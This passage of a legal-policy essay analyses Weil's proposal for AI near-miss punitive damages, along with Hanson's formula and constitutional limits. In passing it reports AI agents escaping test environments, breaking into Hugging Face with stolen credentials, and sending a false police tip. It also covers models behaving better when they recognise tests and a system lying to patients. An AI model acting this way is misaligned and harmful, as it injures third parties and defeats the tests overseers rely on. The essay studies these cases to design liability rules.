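Courts are unlikely to count future people, because tort law doesn't normally compensate for people who were never conceived. This may not matter much to deterrence for a one-in-a-million risk, because if *q* is 10 percent, the award is already $800 billion without them, probably more than the developer could pay. Counting them matters more for smaller risks. At one in a billion, *N* is $80 million without future people and about $13 billion if courts count the next 10,000 years of them. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, so future people would matter most when courts know least about the probability.

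### Adding up the routes to catastrophe

Weil's method for estimating the probability is to divide it into parts. As *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains, experts would list specific ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, some tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it, and others the chance that it would do it if it were capable. Multiplying these together and then by the harm gives the expected harm from that route. The example below uses made-up figures:

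| Route | Capable of it | Takes it, if capable | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables power grids | 20% | 0.5% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Helps a terrorist release a disease | 5% | 0.4% | $3 trillion | $600 million |
| Escapes its developer's control | 1% | 1% | $4 trillion | $400 million |
| Total | | | | $2 billion |

Weil describes the total as a lower bound on *N*, because there may be other routes that nobody evaluated. He lists other warning signs, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown and colluding with other AI systems, but doesn't explain how to convert them into dollars.

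Insurers' experience with terrorism shows how much a list of dangers can omit. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers price recognized dangers fairly well but fail badly with those they haven't thought of. However, the total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed routes aren't too high. If the true chance that the system would attack power grids is 0.1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the total should be $1.2 billion.

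Legislatures have started to name some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan notes that California's definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. New York has a similar provision. A court could start with these lists, though they don't include probabilities.

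Using the same list of routes in every case would also keep developers from paying different amounts for the same risk. That could happen if experts let the accident guide which routes they study, as Weil would have them do. Suppose two developers release identical systems. One system hacks a company, so the experts study attacks on power grids and estimate $1 billion of expected harm. The other tricks its supervisors, so the experts study loss of control and estimate $400 million. Neither group changed a probability because of the accident, so the estimates differ only because the groups studied different routes.

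### What tests can show

Testing capability is the easier part of the estimate. If a system can break into a well-defended network in a laboratory, it can probably break into a similar one outside. Evaluators learn less from a failure, because they may not have found the instructions or tools that would have let the system succeed.

It's much harder to show that a capable system wouldn't do something. Suppose a system gets 30,000 opportunities to take a dangerous route in testing and never takes one. We could then say with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below about 1 in 10,000 per opportunity. But if the system will have 1,000 such opportunities after release, the chance that it takes at least one could still be almost 10 percent. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, a perfect test record is consistent with an *N* anywhere from zero to about $95 billion.

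Some recent models can also recognize when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. If the system recognized nine out of ten tests, only 3,000 of the 30,000 would show how it behaves when unaware of being tested, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 1,000. If it recognized all of them, the tests would provide almost no evidence about that behavior. Evaluators can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test, but it may do so without mentioning it there.

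The break-ins by Anthropic's models raise the opposite difficulty, because Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation. The company could argue that Claude's behavior therefore shows little about what it would do to targets it knew were real. A plaintiff could reply that a system willing to attack whenever it believes it's in a simulation is dangerous, because that belief can be wrong.

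A developer may also have written a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. It would be good evidence of what the developer knew, but it may conclude only that the risk is acceptably low. A developer might call a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million acceptably low, and for a $1 trillion catastrophe the expected harm would be $1 billion in the first case and $1 million in the second.

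Litigants already dispute test results in court. In the *Raine* suit over a teenager's suicide, according to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. A jury in an ordinary suit like this one can ask whether the testing was careful enough, but to estimate *N*, it would have to work out how often a model that passed such tests would still cause a catastrophe.

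### How far apart the experts could be

Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that many people put the chance of doom from AI above 10 percent. Weil answered that the jury would estimate only what this developer should have thought about the danger from this system, not the danger from AI in general. That is the right question, but getting from the overall risk to one system's risk requires another guess, about how the risk is divided among systems. If a hundred systems share a 10 percent risk equally, each carries about 0.1 percent. If nearly all the risk comes from systems that nobody has built yet, the system in the case may carry hardly any.

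Suppose the developer's expert puts *N* at $10 million and the patients' expert puts it at $2 billion. A juror who thinks each is equally likely to be right should use the average, about $1 billion. Even a juror who gives the second expert only a 10 percent chance of being right should arrive at $209 million, of which $200 million comes from the second expert's estimate. Plaintiffs therefore have a good reason to hire the expert with the highest estimate a jury might believe.

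But civil juries usually decide which account is more likely to be true. A juror who did that here would accept the $10 million estimate from the developer's expert, which is about a twentieth of the expected harm implied by the juror's own beliefs. Judges would need to tell jurors to weight each expert's estimate by how likely they think it is to be right, which jurors are not used to doing.

Experts have disagreed almost this much about nuclear power, which they understood far better than AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a 1981 study of nuclear insurance premiums, which inferred that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's latest commissioned report had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. The official estimate was too low even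 though engineers knew how reactors worked and had records of running them. An *N* of $2 billion based on the insurers' estimate would have been $40 million under the government's.

This is encouraging for Weil's idea of bringing in insurers, but their current prices for AI coverage wouldn't help a jury much. Trout, who wrote the paper, reports from conversations with insurers that a few might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of roughly 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. A 6 percent premium is 30 times the expected loss from a 0.2 percent chance of a full payout. A jury couldn't tell from the price whether the insurer thinks the risk is high or is charging more because it knows so little about it.

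### Getting the estimate past a judge

A jury can consider an expert's estimate only if the judge admits it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, judges consider whether the method can be tested, whether it has been through peer review, how often it is wrong, and whether specialists generally accept it. Many states have similar rules.

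Tests of what an AI system can do have a good chance of being admitted as evidence, because the other side's expert can repeat them. The final estimate of the probability of catastrophe is much less likely to be admitted. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody knows how often such forecasts are wrong, and specialists' estimates differ by large factors.

The Supreme Court addressed a similar leap in *General Electric v. Joiner*, a 1997 case about an electrician with lung cancer. His experts had relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with large doses of a chemical. The Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if only the expert's word connects it to the data. The leap from a simulated break-in to a $1 trillion disaster seems at least as large.

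A judge might therefore admit the tests and exclude the total. Because the plaintiffs have to prove *N*, they could then win their case and still receive nothing for the catastrophic risk. The developer's own documents might provide the evidence they need. If its employees wrote before release that the system had a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe, the plaintiffs could usually introduce that as the company's own statement, without calling the employee as an expert. But once companies learned this, their lawyers would tell employees not to write such numbers down.

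A regulator setting a rule also needs an estimate of the risk, but that estimate doesn't have to meet Rule 702's standard for admitting expert testimony.

### Jurors who know how it turned out

Jurors would also know that the accident had happened, which the developer didn't know when it released the system. Reid Hastie and Viscusi argued that juries are likely to set punitive damages badly, largely because jurors can't avoid hindsight bias. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputes their case for change.

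After a near miss, hindsight could push a jury's estimate of the risk up or down. Jurors may think every kind of failure was more likely because an accident happened, or they may conclude that the safeguards worked because no catastrophe followed. Earlier experiments, such as the one about the railroad, involved harms that had occurred, so they provide little evidence about which effect would be stronger.

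A court could reduce the problem by appointing an expert who sees only documents from before the release and hasn't heard about the accident. Finding such an expert might be impossible in a famous case. The expert would also lack the better information that Weil expects juries to have.

### Estimating elasticity

Weil's formula also requires elasticities. On AXRP, he gave the example of a developer that spends a million dollars and reduces the risk of a particular harm by 20 percent. The court would need to know how much the same spending reduces the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe.

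Experts could use attempts to escape a test environment as a substitute measure of catastrophic risk. Suppose they retrain a copy of the clinical trial system to be more honest. Its rate of lying to patients in simulations falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, and its rate of escape attempts falls from 0.4 percent to 0.3 percent. Lying has halved and escape attempts have fallen by a quarter, so the elasticity is 0.5, provided that escape attempts in a test are a good guide to catastrophe. The result also depends on which remedy the experts try. Weil describes options for a developer whose model does badly in testing, from cheaply training away the specific failure to waiting for a breakthrough in alignment, and he expects the cheap fix to leave the underlying problem in place.

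Mistakes about elasticity are less serious than mistakes about *N*, since elasticity only affects how plaintiffs divide the money. But that division affects which accidents a developer tries hardest to avoid. Suppose a system causes two kinds of injury that do equal harm, with elasticities of 0.5 and 0.1, and *N* is $2 billion. The low-elasticity injuries should account for a sixth of the award, or $333 million. If a court treats both kinds alike, they account for $1 billion. A developer that found a cheap way to prevent only those injuries, without reducing the catastrophic risk, could then save $1 billion instead of $333 million until courts adjusted. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says the formula should weight elasticity heavily, for much the same reason.

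### Whether juries' errors cancel out

Weil thinks juries' random errors matter little, but their awards would probably be very erratic. In experiments, mock jurors have tended to agree on how badly a defendant behaved but to award unpredictable amounts, and deliberating made the amounts larger and more variable.

Weil's argument works for a company rich enough to pay whatever a jury awards. Suppose *N* is $2 billion and a near miss is certain, so that $2 billion is also the right award. Half of all juries award $200 million and the other half award $3.8 billion. A company worth $10 billion can pay either amount, so it expects to pay $2 billion. But a company worth only $2 billion would pay $200 million half the time and its entire $2 billion the other half, so it expects to pay $1.1 billion.

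The effect on safety is worse than that figure suggests. Suppose a precaution would cut *N* to $1 billion, and juries would halve their awards accordingly, to either $100 million or $1.9 billion.

| Company's assets | Expects to pay without the precaution | Expects to pay with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1.1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $3 billion | $1.6 billion | $1 billion | $600 million |
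| $4 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The precaution prevents $1 billion of expected harm but saves the smallest company only $100 million, because a harsh jury would take nearly everything the company has whether or not it took the precaution. The company wouldn't buy the precaution if it cost $150 million. With accurate juries, the precaution would have saved the company the full $1 billion. Insurance could restore the incentive if an insurer covered the whole award and charged less to companies that took the precaution, but erratic awards also make insurers less willing to sell the policy.

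This example assumes that juries are as likely to award $1.8 billion too much as $1.8 billion too little. But when people don't know a probability to within a factor of ten, they are more likely to be wrong by a multiple than by a fixed amount. If the right award is $2 billion, and half of juries award a tenth of it ($200 million) while half award ten times it ($20 billion), the average award is $10.1 billion. A developer rich enough to pay $20 billion would expect to pay about five times too much and might abandon a system worth building. The company worth $2 billion can't pay more than that, so it would still expect to pay $1.1 billion, which is too little.

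Awards also have to be right on average at each level of risk, which Weil recognizes when he asks that awards track risk. Suppose half of developers each create $1 billion of expected harm and the other half each create $3 billion, but juries can't tell them apart and award $2 billion against every developer. The average award equals the average expected harm, but a developer that moves from the more dangerous group to the safer one saves nothing in punitive damages.

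### Counting danger signs instead

The checklist Robin Hanson proposed in his 2023 blog post *Foom Liability* would avoid the need to estimate *N*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control before they notice a problem. Hanson is less worried about this than many people are, and he wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and little harm if it is low. He reasoned that near misses should be much more common than such a specific disaster, so penalizing them, with higher penalties for closer ones, would also discourage the disaster.

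He would make developers strictly liable, require insurance, and set damages by the formula

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

*D* is the damages owed and *H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is an amount above zero and *F* a number above one, both of which policymakers would choose. Hanson's *N* is a count, unrelated to expected catastrophic harm. It is the number of these eight conditions that helped cause the harm:

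- The system was improving itself.
- It was agentic, meaning that it acted on its own to reach goals.
- It had a wide scope of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property that didn't belong to its owner.

In the clinical trial, the patients' harm was $10 million. Suppose policymakers also set *M* at $10 million. The damages then depend on *F* and on how many conditions the jury finds:

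| Conditions found | *F* = 2 | *F* = 3 | *F* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $80 million | $180 million | $2 billion |
| 4 | $320 million | $1.62 billion | $200 billion |
| 8 | $5.12 billion | $131 billion | $2 quadrillion |

The system was agentic and deceived people, so at least two conditions apply. With *F* at 10, the damages would be $2 billion, the same as the expected catastrophic harm in Weil's version of the case. With *F* at 2, they would be $80 million. Choosing *F* therefore still requires a judgment about how dangerous AI is, but a legislature rather than juries would make it, once, before any accident.

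Because *M* is above zero, Hanson's formula also penalizes near misses that do very little damage. If an agent's deception cost somebody $1,000, the damages with *F* at 3 would be about $90 million, whereas Weil's formula would give that victim only a small share of the total. Awards as large as Hanson's could bring frightening incidents that hardly hurt anyone to court, but they could also attract many lawsuits over trivial ones. Hanson added in 2024 that only part of the money should go to the people harmed, and the rest to "a much more diffuse recipient."

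Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about AI than Hanson, said that if governments enforced the scheme worldwide, he "could see it actually helping." Another post called *Foom Liability*, on the web forum LessWrong, recommends the scheme as a modest improvement on a pause or ban. Its author wants the most ambitious AI companies to insure against something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damages.

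Weil objects that the conditions count equally and often lack a yes-or-no answer. This objection is strong because each doubtful condition multiplies the whole award. In the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were clearly agentic, had a wide range of abilities and took private code. A jury could also find negligent monitoring, since staff let the test continue after an alert. It might count the escape from the test environment as fighting for control, and the use of other people's credentials as deception. If the harm was $5 million, with *M* at $10 million and *F* at 3, three conditions would give an award of $405 million and six would give about $10.9 billion. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil told AXRP that a lot of discretion would remain.

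Under the formula, developers would also pay more for features that make a system useful. If a safe system's ability to do many tasks contributed to an accident, its developer would owe *F* times as much as the developer of a narrow system.

Weil would welcome a better formula. He said judges probably wouldn't impose one on juries on their own initiative, but a legislature could, and amend it later. He warned against a formula as crude as a mandatory minimum prison sentence.

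A legislature could start with the inputs that are matters of policy, such as the value of a life and whether to count future people. It could also set *N* according to test results. For a system that might do $1 trillion of harm, a statute might look like this, again with made-up figures:

| Tests before release | Assumed chance of catastrophe | *N* |
|---|---|---|
| The system could not take any listed route | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
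| It could, but never tried | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |
| It could, and sometimes tried | 1 in 500 | $2 billion |
| The developer ran no adequate tests | 1 in 500 | $2 billion |

These probabilities would be no better than the opinions of whoever advised the legislature, and a system that recognized it was being tested could be placed in the second row when it belonged in the third. But developers would know the amounts before they released a system, and they wouldn't save money by skipping the tests. Jurors would only have to decide which row applied, which is much closer to the questions they usually answer.

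## Whether American law permits such awards

Even a jury that knew *N* and *q* exactly probably couldn't award the damages Weil's formula requires. Most states allow punitive damages only for reckless or malicious conduct, and many cap the amount. The Constitution limits how far an award may exceed compensation, and it bars juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the suit. A legislature could change the state rules, but the constitutional limits would still apply.

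### When taking a known risk is reckless

In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court said that most states allow punitive damages only for outrageous conduct, which can mean malice, recklessness or, in some states, gross negligence. People are reckless if they know facts that create a high risk of harm to others and deliberately go ahead. They can also be reckless if they know the facts but don't appreciate the danger, when a reasonable person would have. A developer that saw alarming test results and sincerely thought they didn't matter could be reckless in the second way.

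Releasing a model with known risks could therefore already be enough. Suppose that before Weil's clinical trial, the developer's testers found that the system lied to 2 percent of simulated patients, and managers released it anyway without telling the hospital. With 1,000 recruits, they should have expected it to lie to about 20 people. A jury could easily call that reckless toward the patients. A 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe is less clearly a high risk in the legal sense, however terrible the outcome. The patients might not have to prove that it is one, because recklessness toward them would make punitive damages available. But they would still have to persuade the court to include *N* in the amount.

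Even under strict liability, a developer that tested carefully and found nothing would have to compensate the patients but would owe no punitive damages. Weil thinks state courts have the power to award punitive damages for ordinary negligence. Doing so would be a large change to the usual rule, and awarding them under strict liability would be a larger one. If courts make neither change and one in five of the near misses that lead to liability involves recklessness, *q* drops from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the correct award in the clinical trial rises from $20 billion to $100 billion.

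Some states are stricter. Maryland requires an intentional wrong or "actual malice," so knowingly running a risk may not be enough. Its standard jury instruction also says that punitive damages should not be designed to bankrupt the defendant, and an award of *N*/*q* could easily do so.

A plaintiff also has to show that the company itself was reckless, not just one of its employees. The captain of the *Exxon Valdez* had been drinking and left the bridge shortly before a difficult turn. The trial judge told jurors that a corporation is responsible for the reckless acts of its managers. The Supreme Court split evenly on whether this instruction was correct, which left it in place but set no precedent. At OpenAI, the people on call on June 27 let a test continue after an alert. If they had no managerial authority, a plaintiff might have to prove that the managers who wrote the rules for handling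 alerts were reckless.

The Court also treats a risk taken for profit as more blameworthy than other recklessness, and it noted that Exxon gained nothing from its captain's behavior. A developer that released a dangerous system early to get ahead of a competitor would have a harder time arguing that it had nothing to gain.

### Caps and shared awards

When the Court surveyed state law in 2008, Nebraska banned punitive damages entirely, and Louisiana, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Washington allowed them only where a statute authorized them. Many other states capped them. The table shows how some of the ordinary caps from that survey would apply to the clinical trial, where each of 100 patients suffered $100,000 of harm, if each patient sued separately.

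| State | Limit on punitive damages in 2008 | Per patient | All 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Equal to compensation | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Ohio | Twice compensation | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Virginia | $350,000 | $350,000 | $35 million |
| Missouri | Five times compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Alabama | Three times compensation or $1.5 million, whichever is greater | $1.5 million | $150 million |

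Weil's example calls for $20 million per patient, or $200 million if *q* is 10 percent. Under the Alabama cap, the highest in the table, the patients would receive less than 1 percent of the $20 billion the formula requires.

These caps also keep the award from rising with the risk. Under the Ohio cap, the developer would owe at most $20 million whether *N* was $2 billion or $200 million, so it would save nothing in punitive damages by making the system ten times safer. Some states made exceptions for worse conduct. Alaska had a higher cap for defendants who acted for profit and knew the consequences, and Oklahoma had no cap for conduct that was intentional, malicious and life-threatening.

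Some states also take a share of punitive awards. In principle this suits Weil's scheme, which works even if the patients don't keep the money. However, it gives both sides a reason to settle. Suppose a patient is certain to win $20 million in punitive damages and the state takes 75 percent. She would keep $5 million, so both she and the developer would prefer any settlement between $5 million and $20 million to a judgment. If they settle for $8 million and the state's share applies only to court judgments, the state gets nothing and the developer pays 40 percent of what it should. A legislature could claim a share of settlements too, but the parties could then call most of the money compensation.

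### How far an award can exceed compensation

Even without a state cap, a court would have to compare the award with the harm. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a punitive award as too large, which it had not done in decades. Ira Gore had bought a new BMW, and the company had not told him that it had repainted the car. The jury found that this cost him $4,000, and Alabama's highest court allowed $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a company must have fair notice of how severely a state may punish it. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the plaintiff's actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties exist for similar conduct.

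In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and that when compensation is substantial, the limit may be an amount equal to it. In *Exxon*, the Court cut the punitive damages to the level of compensation. It decided that case under maritime common law, not the Constitution, so the ruling doesn't bind state courts.

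| Case | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gore* | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Too large |
| *State Farm* | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Too large |
| *Exxon* | $507.5 million | $2.5 billion | 5 to 1 | Cut to 1 to 1 |
| Clinical trial, awarding *N* | $10 million | $2 billion | 200 to 1 | |
| Clinical trial, awarding *N*/*q* | $10 million | $20 billion | 2,000 to 1 | |

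At nine times compensation, the patients could receive $90 million in punitive damages. If *q* is 10 percent, the developer would expect to pay $9 million for creating $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm, or less than half a cent for each dollar of that harm.

The limit is not absolute, but none of the grounds for exceeding it here comes close to justifying a ratio of 2,000 to 1. In *Gore*, the Supreme Court said that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect, or when a particularly egregious act causes only a small economic loss. The patients also have a better case on reprehensibility than Gore did, because they suffered physical injuries and the developer may have disregarded their safety. Deceit also counts toward reprehensibility, but here the deceit came from the software, and a court would have to decide whether to blame a developer that never wanted it.

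Polinsky and Shavell's ordinary multiplier fares better because it keeps the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in single digits as long as the probability of liability is at least 10 percent. At 1 percent the ratio is 99 to 1, and a court would probably object. The exception for injuries that are hard to detect supports a larger multiplier, although the Supreme Court gave that reasoning little weight in *State Farm*.

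Comparing the award with civil penalties doesn't help Weil either. Alabama could have fined BMW at most $2,000 for a violation. California's 2025 law on frontier AI capped civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so a $20 billion award would be 20,000 times as large.

### One state and everyone else

BMW had sold 983 repainted cars as new, but only 14 of them in Alabama. The Supreme Court held that Alabama could act to protect its own consumers and economy, but could not use punitive damages to impose its policy on the whole country. A court applying this literally to AI might count only its own state's share of *N*. Rhode Island, where Weil helped write a bill, has about 1.1 million of the world's eight billion people. If a system carries a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction and *N* is $80 billion, Rhode Island's share is about $11 million.

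A good reply is that Rhode Island can't protect its own residents from human extinction without affecting everyone else, because a developer can't prevent extinction in one state alone. BMW could have disclosed repairs only in Alabama, and the Court noted that nothing in the record showed the company would have to change its national policy to comply with Alabama law. The reply is weaker for risks that a developer could reduce locally, for example by withholding a feature from users in one state.

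### Harm to people outside the suit

A case about cigarettes poses an even more serious obstacle. Jesse Williams smoked Marlboros and died of lung cancer, and an Oregon jury found that Philip Morris had deceived him about the danger. The jury awarded his widow about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. Her lawyer had asked jurors to think about how many other people like Williams there had been in Oregon over the previous 40 years.

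In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. The Court reasoned that the company had no chance to defend itself against those people's claims, for example by showing that a particular smoker knew the risks, and that jurors would have to speculate about how many victims there were and how seriously they were injured. It sent the case back without deciding whether punitive damages of nearly 100 times the compensatory damages were too high.

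Almost all of *N* is harm to people who are not in court. With a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and a value of $10 million per life, each patient's expected loss is $10, so the 100 patients together account for $1,000 of an *N* of $80 billion. If the jury could charge the developer only for the risk to the people in court, the charge would be negligible.

The rule in *Williams* may matter more than the ratio, because a court can make an exception to the ratio when the facts are unusual, while *Williams* restricts the reasons for an award of any size. If jurors add $500,000 to a patient's award to punish the developer for endangering the rest of humanity, the award is unconstitutional even though it is only five times her compensation. A judge who told jurors to calculate *N* would be instructing them to add up possible harm to strangers.

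Weil's supporters could argue that *Williams* concerned people who had been hurt and could bring their own suits. If each of them also won punitive damages, the company might pay repeatedly for the same harm. A developer charged for *N* doesn't face that risk, because nobody will sue over a catastrophe that didn't happen. The distinction is reasonable, but the objection about speculation is even stronger for a disaster that exists only in experts' estimates. The Supreme Court also said that the potential harm its earlier cases allowed judges to consider was harm that the defendant could have caused the plaintiff.

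The decision still lets jurors consider danger to the public when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court added that a lawyer can argue that conduct posed a grave public risk even if it hurt nobody else. The patients could therefore tell the jury that the developer had endangered millions of people. That might persuade jurors to award nine times compensation instead of two, but they couldn't calculate a dollar amount for the danger and add it to the award.

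*Williams* is also a problem for the ordinary multiplier. If a company pays for one accident in four, Polinsky and Shavell's $400,000 award for a $100,000 injury also covers three accidents that hurt other people. Colby (2008) ended an article on the decision by asking whether it meant "the end of law and economics." A court might avoid the problem by calculating the award from only the plaintiff's own harm and the probability of liability, without mentioning other victims. The result would still be $400,000, but this method can't turn a patient's $10 into $80 billion.

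Justice Breyer, who wrote the Court's opinion in *Williams*, had quoted Shavell's formula eleven years earlier in a separate opinion in *Gore* and suggested that this kind of theory could keep awards from being arbitrary. As he described it, jurors would estimate the total harm from the defendant's conduct, divide it by the likely number of successful lawsuits, and add generous legal costs. The 14 repainted cars in Alabama represented $56,000 of harm, so if two owners sued successfully, each would receive $28,000 plus costs. But that calculation includes the losses of the other 12 owners, which is hard to reconcile with his opinion in *Williams*.

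### Harm that could have happened to the plaintiff

The most useful precedent for Weil is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages. That ratio, 526 to 1, is higher than the one it rejected in *Gore*. TXO, an oil and gas company, had used a worthless deed to try to avoid paying royalties. The plaintiffs estimated that the scheme would have cost them between $5 million and $8.3 million if it had worked. Three justices considered the award acceptable in light of that potential loss, even if the loss was really closer to $1 million. Three others voted to uphold the award on different grounds.

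Their opinion quoted an example that closely resembles a near miss, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury may award thousands of dollars in punitive damages to discourage him from doing it again. *Williams* limits the argument but doesn't eliminate it, because the bullet could also have killed the owner of the glasses.

Extinction would kill every patient in the clinical trial, so each of them could make a similar argument. How much the argument would help depends on whether the court discounts the potential loss by its probability. The next table assumes a limit of nine to one, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and $10 million per life.

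| Harm the court counts | Harm per patient | Maximum punitive award per patient | All 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual injury | $100,000 | $900,000 | $90 million |
| Injury plus the expected value of her own death | $100,010 | $900,090 | $90 million |
| Injury plus the full value of her own death | $10.1 million | $90.9 million | $9.1 billion |

Counting the full value of each patient's life raises the limit about 100-fold, to $9.1 billion. That is still only about a ninth of *N*, before dividing by *q*.

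A court probably wouldn't extend the ruling that far. TXO intended to take the plaintiffs' money, while no developer intends to kill its customers. The opinion also refers to harm "likely to result," which hardly describes a one-in-a-million event. And the jury would still have to base the award on the danger to the patient, and couldn't use it to charge the developer for the danger to everyone else.

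*TXO* would be more useful where a near miss could have done much more damage to the same victim. Suppose OpenAI's agents did $5 million of damage to Hugging Face but could easily have destroyed $500 million worth of its systems. Punitive damages of $500 million would be 100 times the actual harm but about equal to the potential harm. Such an award would give developers a substantial reason to prevent break-ins, but it would still charge OpenAI only for the harm its agents could have done to Hugging Face.

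### Paying for harm to society

Sharkey, the law professor who thinks states could still adopt deterrence as a goal, has proposed another way around the problem, which is to treat some punitive damages as compensation to society, both for specific injuries to people who aren't plaintiffs and for more diffuse harm (Sharkey 2003). TOTM's summary, *'Punitive Damages as Societal Damages,' by Catherine M. Sharkey*, describes a mismatch between the public purposes of punitive damages and the private lawsuits in which a single plaintiff usually collects them.

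This would help with ordinary AI accidents that injure many people who never sue. If a system injured 1,000 patients and only 100 went to court, a fund could collect money for the other 900. Sharkey (2021), in *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages*, discusses such funds, which legislatures, courts or settling parties could create. She suggests that treating punitive damages as societal damages would also affect how courts review awards for excessiveness and whether insurers may cover them. Weil's scheme depends on insurance to pay its largest awards.

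But compensation requires a loss. The missing 900 patients have medical bills, whereas the people counted in *N* were only exposed to a danger that passed. A court could call that danger a diffuse harm to society, but the developer would then be paying for a risk, which tort law rarely allows. Renaming the award also wouldn't make *N* less speculative, so the Court's concerns in *Williams* would remain.

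Class actions have a similar limit. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Sharkey Paper on Classwide Punitive Damages*, the usual pessimism about classwide punitive damages underestimates their societal side. A class action would bring all 1,000 patients into the suit, so they would no longer be strangers to it. But to cover *N*, the class would have to include everyone alive, and almost none of them would have an injury to sue over.

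### What a statute could change

A state legislature could let courts award punitive damages after a near miss without proof of recklessness, and it could exempt those awards from the state's cap. It could also publish the amounts in advance, such as in a table based on a system's test results. Developers would then have the fair notice that BMW lacked, and judges would have a statutory penalty to compare with the award. But the statute couldn't authorize a jury to punish a company for harm to people who aren't parties to the case.

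A government civil penalty would be easier to defend legally, because the government represents the public and can seek money for risk to everyone, unlike a single private plaintiff. It could also act when nobody has damages to claim, as with the false tip that one of Anthropic's agents sent to the Philadelphia police. Penalizing those incidents too would raise *q*, so the penalty for each one could be smaller.

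The Constitution also limits statutory penalties. The opinion in *TXO* cites a 1915 case in which the Court set aside $6,300 in penalties against a telephone company. The company had acted in good faith, had not departed from any known standard and had no way to test its policy in court beforehand. A developer that took every known precaution but faced a $20 billion penalty would make the same argument. A clear statute would weaken that argument, because the developer would have known what it might owe. The argument would be weaker still if the developer had broken a specific rule, such as a testing requirement.

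Trout's fee on training runs would avoid most of these difficulties, because no court would have to justify it as punishment for misconduct.

### The bills of 2026 and federal pre-emption

The bills now under discussion mostly deal with whether a developer is liable, not how much it should pay for a catastrophe that didn't happen. The strict liability rule in the Rhode Island and New York bills that Weil worked on would help the patients in the clinical trial get their $10 million in compensation, but by itself it would not entitle them to any part of *N*, because they would still have to meet the ordinary requirements for punitive damages. The same is true of the strict liability rule in the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

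Senators of both parties have been pushing to make AI companies liable for hacks by their systems. Such a rule would help a company like Hugging Face recover its repair costs, but it would cover catastrophic risk only if Congress also addressed punitive damages or created a separate penalty. The AI Kill Switch Act's reporting requirements could indirectly help plaintiffs show what a developer's managers knew. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027.

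In *Gore*, the Supreme Court said that Congress could set a disclosure policy for the whole country, though no single state could. A federal penalty for near misses would therefore avoid the objection that one state was regulating the rest of the country.

Congress could also override, or pre-empt, state law to bar punitive damages, but courts don't assume that it has done so just because it regulates the same activity. The Supreme Court rejected Exxon's argument that federal penalties for water pollution ruled out punitive damages for the fishermen's losses. It found no clear sign that Congress meant to take over the whole field, and no basis for keeping compensatory damages while removing punitive ones. It cited *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, a 1984 case in which it had allowed punitive damages against a nuclear company despite federal safety regulation.

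A federal AI safety law that didn't mention tort suits would probably leave punitive damages in place. A clause that blocked state "regulation" of AI would be more dangerous for Weil's scheme. The Supreme Court observed in *Gore* that a state can regulate through a jury's damages award as much as through a statute, and developers could quote that to argue that the clause covers lawsuits. Weil therefore has good reason to want any federal law to preserve tort claims explicitly.

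### Countries without punitive damages

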